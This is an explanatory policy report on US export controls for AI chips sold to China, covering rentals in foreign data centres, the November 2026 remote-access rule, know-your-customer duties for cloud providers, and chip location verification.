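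President Trump's policy on chip sales to China itself has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and that summer it allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much faster H200 in return for a 25% payment to the government. BIS had normally refused licences for such chips under a *presumption of denial*, but according to the Federal Register (2026), it then switched to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast.

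The January 2026 rule requires the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and requires the buyer to screen the people who will use the chips. It also caps the volume of sales, protects American buyers, and requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of each shipment in the United States.

Oddly, the policy also made it easier for a Chinese company to get H200s in Beijing than at a subsidiary in Malaysia. An application for chips in Beijing would be considered on its merits, but the presumption of denial still applied to the Malaysian subsidiary. If the company rented H200s from a Malaysian company instead, usually nobody needed a licence.

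### Why renting abroad was legal

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing over a network was a service, not an export, and reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who rents a chip sends in data and receives results, but never receives the chip or its design. However, letting a foreigner download controlled software did count as an export.

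A Malaysian company could import Nvidia chips without a licence, because Malaysia was not on the list of restricted destinations, and then rent them to a Chinese AI developer. Some rentals could still require a licence. In May 2025, for example, BIS warned that a cloud company might need one if it knew that a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but renting chips for ordinary commercial training was still allowed without one.

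Renting gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could import. Data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*. Parekh argues that the US government had chosen most of this system, and for good reasons. For Washington, renting has an advantage over shipping because a cloud company can cut off a foreign customer in minutes, whereas nobody can remotely switch off an ordinary GPU in Beijing. But a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on purchased chips, and the customer keeps it when the contract ends.

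### The case of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to tell legal rental from smuggling. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had grown out of a Chinese gaming company and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China.

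If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers rented them, the business was probably legal. If it sent the chips on to China, it needed a licence. It would also have needed a licence to receive them if it was really a Chinese-headquartered company operating from Singapore. An investigator would therefore want to know where the chips are, who controls Megaspeed and who rented computing time.

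No court or agency appears to have publicly found that Megaspeed broke US export law. The Justice Department is investigating, and Nvidia is reportedly a witness. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had checked and found no sign that Megaspeed's chips had been diverted.

US export controls restrict the shipment of advanced chips to China, but they generally don't stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centres abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, shows how hard it can be to tell legal rental from smuggling. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

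Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule that followed as the first policy response to the scandal, but officials had been considering it for longer than that suggests. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, described the idea in August, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the rule might help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau itself, with writing the rule, which is unusual.

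### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule uses controls on chips to restrict what data centres can do with them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, oversimplifies the rule by saying it treats remote access as an export. Wiley finds that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely reversed it.

The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains its main provision, section 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.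 The embargoed countries, group D:5 in the regulations, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places also count, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in London.

In US export law, *knowledge* includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately ignores the signs. Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a new Malaysian company that has already announced a Chinese AI developer as its only tenant. The server maker cannot avoid the rule by not asking who will use the chips. It would be in a much better position if the Malaysian company had many local customers and signed up the Chinese developer a year after the sale.

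In that second case the data-centre operator would need a licence, because a change from a permitted use to a restricted one counts as a new transfer even if the chips never move. This also applies to someone who bought the chips second-hand. A company cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content does not apply.

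The limit applies to a single data centre or to several *linked* ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing for "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity", so an operator with ten small Chinese customers would be safer counting their combined computing towards the limit.

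Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, which uses such systems to choose videos. But the same GPUs can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so an inspector would have to check what they were running.

Data centres that already provided more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so an operator could lose its supply of new chips even if it bought its existing ones legally. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, which may worry operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

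A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Some shipments already on their way have until 21 December to arrive.

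The two provisions can produce quite different results for similar data centres:

| Data centre and Chinese customers | New licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor, no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Johor, no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must file reports |
| American company in Johor, Chinese customers using 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customers |
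| Japanese company in Osaka, Chinese customers using 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customers |
| Japanese company in Osaka, Chinese customers using 500 H100s | No |
| American company in Texas with chips bought in the US, Chinese customers using 2,000 H100s | Apparently not |

The last row follows from the rule's reliance on exports. A chip bought and used inside the United States has not been exported, and these regulations use "transfer" only for transfers within a foreign country. *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis's December article on the new restrictions (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), notes that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials can inspect such sites more easily than ones in Johor, but the computing is just as useful to the customer.

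Some press accounts make the rule sound narrower than it is. Johnson describes restrictions on data centres "in arms-embargoed nations", but the remote-access provision depends on where the customer has its headquarters. Parekh describes a rule requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries, but the rule also affects data centres elsewhere, such as in Japan. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that the Chinese internet company Tencent was using Nvidia chips through a Japanese company, Datasection, which had ordered about 15,000 Blackwell GPUs. If restricted companies used all of them, the total would be more than 40 times the limit.

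### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The number of chips that fit under the limit is:

chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

For the H100, this is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 chips. Faster chips use up the allowance sooner:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,000 | 600 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 37,000 | 325 |
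| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 300 |

A data centre could give Chinese customers access to four of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks without a licence, but a fifth would take it over the limit. Four racks would be enough for many university departments and start-ups, but not for a company trying to match the leading AI developers. Running at 30% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about 17 months to complete 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and roughly 130 years to train GPT-6 Astra.

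The limit applies to processing capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. Ten thousand H100s used for one hour far exceed the limit of 12 million TPP, while 700 used for a year stay below it but do more than 600 times as much work. This makes the rule simple to apply to long contracts for a fixed number of chips. It suits ordinary cloud rental less well, because the number of chips a customer uses may change from minute to minute.

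A customer could also spread its work among unconnected companies. Ten operators providing 700 H100s each would supply 7,000 in total, and each would stay below the limit. Training one model across ten sites is difficult, though developers are getting better at it, and sites used this way might count as linked. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copy of the finished model. Each operator would see only its own part, so regulators would need some way to recognise the same customer at several companies.

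### Custom chips

Export controls cover the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. The regulations classify a chip by its performance and purpose, and every chip in the table is well above the 4,800 TPP at which the controls begin. An export does not require a sale, so the controls also apply when Google sends TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore for use in its cloud.

As an American company, Google would be exempt from the special licence for Singapore, but it would still need one if it knew that the site would provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Google can see who its customers are when it rents out TPUs itself, but when it sells them to a foreign cloud company, it has to find out whom that company plans to serve, as Nvidia does now.

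The November rule also makes it harder for some newcomers to have custom chips made. In 2024 it emerged that dies TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, matched those in Huawei's AI processors. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. For example, a trusted packaging company could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI chip. Large designers such as Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon were on an approved list and avoided the presumption.

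BIS now gives designers it has not approved fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Stan reports that the tighter checks apply to designers in the countries that now face a licence requirement. A Singaporean start-up with an ordinary phone processor may therefore have to do more to prove that it is not designing an AI chip. The change is aimed at front companies, but it will also place some burden on honest small designers.

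### The first weeks

The rule has affected business well before the February deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told the manufacturers of its AI servers to stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly warned buyers in the region that they cannot fill existing orders. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

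AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure is early, and the delayed business may resume if BIS grants licences quickly. It also does not measure Nvidia's losses, because demand for AI chips is still so strong that a customer elsewhere may take a server that cannot go to Malaysia. A Malaysian company that borrowed money to build for a Chinese tenant has fewer alternatives.

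SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China itself. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is roughly 750,000 chips. They would be equivalent to 750,000 H100s if they were all H100s, or about 1.9 million if they were all Blackwells. This is compatible with Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for the end of 2025, especially as smugglers have had most of another year since then.

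Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is public customs data, in which China records imports of servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went next, so a Taiwanese server that passed through Malaysia would appear only in China's figures. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

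The prices are more suspicious. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for most ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-GPU server, that would buy about 220,000 GPUs, which would need around 0.44 gigawatts. The public figures could therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years or on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The trade data make large-scale smuggling look likely, but they cannot identify individual chips.

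### Can the United States enforce it?

A customs officer can inspect a shipment of chips but has no comparable way to see who is using a chip in a data centre. To find out, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to examine contracts, ownership records and computer logs, often in another country and with that government's permission. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's capacity to do this. In the early years of the chip controls, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

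BIS's workload will also grow. It expected its January rule on H200-class chips to produce only about 100 more licence applications a year, but the November rule covers every non-exempt shipment of advanced AI chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, which are major hubs for data centres and electronics. Slow reviews will delay honest buyers as well as suspicious ones, but quick approvals may miss a shell company.

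BIS gets some help from Nvidia, server makers and banks, which all have a strong interest in avoiding an American investigation. The halted shipments and suspended loans show that a rule can change behaviour before officials inspect anything. A few large suppliers are easy to deter, but they may also refuse legitimate customers, while determined evaders may set up new companies in countries that nobody is watching yet.

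The rule does little about chips that smugglers have already taken to China. By closing a legal alternative, it may make smuggled chips more valuable. The licences for the five countries partly offset this by making it harder to buy chips there for either purpose. Checking cloud companies' customers and using technology to verify chips' locations could help, though each deals with a different part of the problem.

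Congress may strengthen BIS's legal position through the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit authority to control foreign adversaries' use of American technology over a network. BIS could then regulate a harmful rental itself, without relying on the export or transfer of a chip. The bill could, in principle, also cover Chinese customers of data centres in the United States. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but on 4 December SemiAnalysis still listed it among forthcoming legislation. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

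The bill would settle who has the authority to act, but BIS would still have to write the details and find staff to enforce them. BIS's current rule is also provisional, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The 12 million limit and the definition of linked sites are obvious candidates for revision.

### Allies and lost sales

The five countries named in the rule have little reason to welcome it. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States and Singapore is a close security partner, yet their companies now need American permission for chips that a nearby American competitor can receive without it. Malaysia had already begun requiring a permit for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. Local officials know the companies and can enter the buildings, so BIS may lose its best source of information if its policy offends them.

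Washington has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. According to Stan, the possible penalties include import restrictions, further licence requirements and additions to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. Such threats may lead a government that had been ignoring evasion to cooperate. A country could also conclude that relying on American chips is risky, although it would currently have few good alternatives.

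Opponents of export controls argue that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The first claim is weak while Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, but it would become stronger if demand fell, because Chinese customers would be harder to replace. Nvidia would also lose some of the loyalty that comes from having Chinese engineers write software for CUDA.

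The effect on Chinese chipmakers depends on the time frame. Huawei still supplies only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. Its output is limited by shortages of advanced manufacturing and memory rather than by demand, so a company such as ByteDance or Tencent that loses its rented chips in Malaysia cannot quickly get the same amount of computing power from Huawei. Over ten years, a guaranteed market could help Chinese chipmakers pay for new factories. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas. That would be a sensible response to the new limit, since running a model is easier to split among small sites than training one.

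### China's own restrictions

The Chinese government has also restricted its companies' purchases of American chips, which weakens the argument that Chinese self-reliance is simply a reaction to US controls. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and later discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips contain hidden ways to control them. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects.

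When BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chips were not allowed into the country. Later that month, Beijing reportedly approved a first batch for a few large companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. China appears to want enough American chips to keep its best AI developers competitive, but not so many that those developers stop buying from Huawei.

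Renting chips abroad suited Beijing's policy well because Chinese developers could use Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia or Japan while data centres in China bought Chinese ones. Without foreign rentals, Beijing must choose between allowing more H200 imports, if Washington will license them, and accepting that its leading developers will have less computing power until Huawei can produce more chips.

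## What should cloud companies have to know about their customers?

A data-centre operator can obey the November 2026 rule only if it knows which of its customers have a parent company in China. Banks have done similar checks for decades. To prevent money laundering, they have to establish who a customer is, who ultimately owns it and whether its transactions make sense, a process called *know your customer* (KYC). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States require similar checks by companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

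Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposing that cloud companies become *regulatory intermediaries*, private firms that do part of a regulator's work, as airlines do when they check passengers' identities and stop some from boarding. Cloud companies would protect the models on their machines, keep records of who used how much compute, check what AI developers tell the government, and cut off customers who break the rules. Cloud companies are well placed to do this because they already have a contract with each customer and control the machines.

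### Following a large order

Suppose a start-up asks a cloud company for 50,000 H100s to train a language model. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the cloud company would first establish the start-up's *identity* by collecting proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, then checking them against government registers. The start-up has probably already given most of this information to its bank.

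The next step is to identify who ultimately owns the customer. American financial rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control of a company or holds at least 25% of it. The cloud company would record each owner's name, nationality, home address and identity number, and check the owners against sanctions lists and the Entity List. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend software that searches corporate filings for hidden links, although the software can find only what is in its database.

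The start-up would also describe its *intended use* and name anyone to whom it plans to sublet chips. The cloud company could compare this with the start-up's known business. A small biology laboratory that wanted a huge amount of compute, for example, would need to explain why. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such comparisons as low, because a front company can choose a business that needs a lot of compute. They rate thorough identity checks as medium.

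Once the chips are running, *monitoring* means adding up chip hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, the start-up would trigger the first warning after about 39 days and the second after 62, and reach the threshold after 78. In practice, the provider would know about the planned use much earlier, because customers usually negotiate orders of this size with sales staff.

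*Reporting* would be selective. The government would define high-risk profiles, such as customers who have unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern, or who request far more compute than today's best models need. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, rather than sending officials every customer's records.

*Refusal* is the last step. The provider could turn away a company on the Entity List, or withhold chips until a developer proved that it had notified the government of its training run. It could also stop a single job or reduce the number of chips a customer can use. Heim and colleagues want an appeals process. A start-up would need one, since losing its chips for a few months could put it out of business.

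### What providers can see without reading customers' data

Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information to send bills and keep their machines working:

| Information | What it can show | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is probably behind the account | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
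| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | What kind of job it is | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | Providers do not normally look |

A customer's chip hours give only an upper limit on the computing used to train any one model. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times what the final run takes. A customer that has used 10^26 operations may have done no training run larger than 5×10^25. It may also have trained nothing and used all the computing to answer users' questions.

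A provider can tell these cases apart through *workload classification*, which infers the type of job from its pattern of activity. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns but send little to the internet, whereas a chatbot service constantly receives questions and sends answers.

Early classifiers reached 95% accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT. Heim and colleagues doubted that the classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to hide what they were doing.

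*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a classifier could detect AI training that had been deliberately disguised. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of GPU and recorded nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use but none of the customer's data. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Against the hardest disguises, designed by someone who could study an earlier version of the classifier, it was right only 43–87% of the time. It did much better when a job used several data-centre GPUs, as every large training run does, but the largest machine tested had eight GPUs.

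Power use alone may be nearly as informative. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a meter for a whole data centre. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the data were simulated.

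Training is hard to disguise without using much more computation. Because training adjusts the model's weights, processing a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as it does in inference. The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found failed at least 87% of the time over a full day. In small experiments, it also raised the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

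False alarms are a more practical problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly identified about 3% of other work as training. A provider that applied it to 10,000 customers who were not training anything would suspect about 300 of them. If the provider checked only its 40 largest such customers, it would suspect about one and could ask that customer to explain. Classification therefore works best as a check on what a few large customers have declared.

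No classifier can be used to determine why someone is training a model, because a system for designing pathogens and one for designing medicines could produce the same power readings. Heim and colleagues conclude that checking which data a customer used, or whether it ran a safety test, currently requires access to its code or data.

### Four attempts to put it into law

American lawmakers and officials have tried several versions of these duties since 2023, and none is in force:

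| Measure | What it meant for cloud companies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Report very large training runs by foreign customers, once the Commerce Department had written the rules | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Identify all foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and report those training runs | Apparently never made final |
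| California SB 1047 | Identify any customer renting enough compute to train one of the largest models, and be able to shut its work down | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Cloud Security Act | Permission to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Introduced June 2026, not law |

Cloud records could also have helped officials check developers' own reports of large training runs, but the duty to report those runs ended with the 2023 order too.

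The January 2024 proposal rested partly on an older order, which President Trump signed in 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. That order survived the revocation, so the Commerce Department could still finish the identification rule. The rule's scope is better suited to stopping hackers than to regulating AI, because it would cover a foreigner who rents one cheap server but not an American company that rents 50,000 GPUs. Critics said the rule would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and American cloud companies' sales.

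SB 1047 was closer to what Egan and Heim proposed, since it covered American customers and applied only to very large amounts of compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. California's later law, SB 53, left out the duties on cloud companies.

The Cloud Security Act, which addresses a narrower problem, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. US law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. A company that reports a suspicious customer therefore takes a legal risk. John Moolenaar, the bill's co-sponsor, said it would require companies to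 verify users' identities, but the description from Gottheimer's office mentions only voluntary reports.

The *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) was formally introduced on 30 June and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it became law, a company could choose not to look closely at a customer paying it millions of dollars.

Export controls now put the strongest legal pressure on cloud companies to know their customers. Under the November rule, ownership matters once restricted customers use about 760 H100s in a data centre, but training a model with 10^26 operations in a few months takes tens of thousands of H100s. Some providers will therefore have to investigate much smaller customers than Egan and Heim intended. Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors accredited by BIS check whether companies have investigated their customers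 properly, but no accreditation system existed when they wrote in mid-2026.

### Shell companies and resellers

A company that wants to hide its owner can put the shares in other people's names. Five front men with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold. The person giving them orders would still count as an owner under the control test, but control is much harder to see in a register.

From January 2024, a federal rule required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, which Egan and Heim hoped would make it harder for customers to hide their ownership. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, so a cloud company would have to rely more on the customer's own statements, foreign registers and private investigators. For very large orders, it could also ask where the money came from, since a new company with no products and $100 million to spend must have outside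 funding.

A cloud company that rents chips to a reseller may know the reseller well but have no idea who uses the chips. The January 2024 proposal would have applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services, and Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone a customer sublets to. The company that deals directly with the final user is best placed to check that user. But the company that supplies the chips needs a right to see the results, because otherwise an unscrupulous reseller could falsely claim to have done the check.

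### Split orders

Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. Cloud customers could split training runs in the same way. The start-up with 50,000 H100s could train for about 16 days at each of five cloud companies. Each company would see only 2×10^25 operations, too few to trigger even the 50% warning.

Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how much compute a customer uses at one time, as well as in total. Using 50,000 chips would stand out, even for only 16 days. If the start-up instead used 10,000 chips at each of the five companies at once, the sites would have to exchange data during training, and cloud companies already measure the traffic entering and leaving their networks.

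Neither clue proves that two customers are the same, so providers would also have to compare their records. Competition law may restrict this because the providers are rivals. Egan and Heim ask for official guidance and suggest *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the others. This method would miss a customer that used a different shell company with each provider, unless both providers had correctly identified the owner.

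### Developers that own their data centres

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about half of the compute that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. These three mostly use their own or their parent companies' chips. When they do, a KYC check would add nothing, because the company would be investigating itself.

Heim and colleagues want a cloud company's internal use to count towards any threshold, with additional outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. They extend this to close partnerships, since a cloud company that owns part of a developer has a reason to overlook its violations. But once inspectors have to examine a developer's own data centre, they are regulating the developer directly. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Perhaps for this reason, only two include KYC for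 cloud companies, while seven include on-site inspectors.

Some compute lies outside both groups. Ansari notes that a provider's records do not cover chips on a customer's own premises, and warns that rules aimed only at hyperscalers would miss open-weight models that people run elsewhere.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with privacy rules. It also expresses doubt that large-scale customer monitoring would be legal or commercially viable. These are strong objections to a rule that covers every customer, such as the January 2024 proposal. They are weaker against checks on companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on compute, although those companies' directors and owners would still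 have to hand over personal details.

An American provider with a data centre in Germany might have to give US officials information about customers that European law protects. Egan and Heim worry that strict American rules could drive customers to countries with looser ones, and recommend an international body to align standards, like the one for banking. That risk is limited for now, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and a customer that needs 50,000 advanced chips has few alternatives.

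Usage records can also reveal trade secrets. A sudden jump in chip hours may show that a developer has started training its next model. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Google, which sells competing models. Google already needs those figures for billing, so the risk exists without KYC, but KYC could increase it by adding documents about Anthropic's plans or by sharing records with other providers. A law could require the provider to keep KYC files away from staff who build or sell its own models.

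Banks' experience suggests that customer checks can become very expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. But they have to check millions of ordinary customers, while a high compute threshold would affect only a few dozen companies. A $200,000 investigation would add 0.2% to the cost of a $100 million order, but would make no sense for a student renting one GPU for a weekend.

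Egan and Heim therefore suggest light identity checks for customers in general and a full investigation of those above the threshold. The light checks need more justification than the full investigations, because they affect far more people and are less likely to find anything important. For a customer who rents a handful of chips, the payment details that a provider already holds are probably enough. The threshold, like those in AI laws, would need regular review as developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

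## Can chips prove where they are and what they are doing?

Customer checks cannot find smuggled chips, and they add little when a developer trains models in its own data centre. Chips could supply some of the missing evidence themselves. Nvidia's H100 already contains a secret key that it can use to sign messages, and counters that record how much work it does. Nvidia added both for commercial reasons, and they may be much less reliable when a chip's owner wants to cheat.

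### Measuring distance by delay

*Location verification* relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a *landmark server*, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and notes how long the reply took.
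4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The number has to be new each time, because otherwise someone could store an old reply on a machine near the server. The calculation is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply to a signal arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the sender. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which would reduce the distance to about 1,000 km if the signal went through ordinary fibre. A cheat might have a faster radio link, so a cautious regulator would use 1,500 km, which is the physical limit.

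The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend and every machine on the way adds delay. These delays can only make a chip seem further away, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

Timing a chip's replies to a server can show that the chip is nearby, but not that it is far away. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could have come from almost anywhere in China, but also from the building next door, because a busy network or a dishonest owner can delay it. Regulators would therefore have to require proof that a chip is somewhere permitted.

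Servers near a border need much faster replies. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out a Chinese location only if the reply took less than a millisecond. Ansari cites an analysis by Brass and Aarne, which estimates that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Somebody would still have to investigate chips that failed to reply.

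Many of the chips that fail a location test would do so for innocent reasons, such as a power cut or a broken connection. Chips at some very secure sites would also fail, because the draft SL5 standard keeps the most valuable models on a network with no internet connection. Inspectors could count the chips at those sites instead. A regulator also needs a register of exported chips, or it won't notice when one stops replying. The test doesn't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company is renting it.

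### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari reviewed the policy and engineering literature and rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. The ratings reflect the most advanced public version of each mechanism, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious view. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that it is only a concept. The table adds performance throttling, which other researchers have simulated:

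| Mechanism | What it could enforce | Hardware needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Bans on sending chips to certain countries | A secret key and secure firmware, already in the H100 | Near-term |
| Signed usage records | Limits on training compute | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Requires R&D |
| Renewable licence | Cutting off smuggled chips | Circuits that stop or slow an unlicensed chip | Requires R&D |
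| Performance throttling | Slowing a suspicious job | Small additions to the chip's memory system | Simulated |
| Network limits | A maximum cluster size | Restricted switches, or restrictions inside the chip | Near-term for switches, speculative inside chips |

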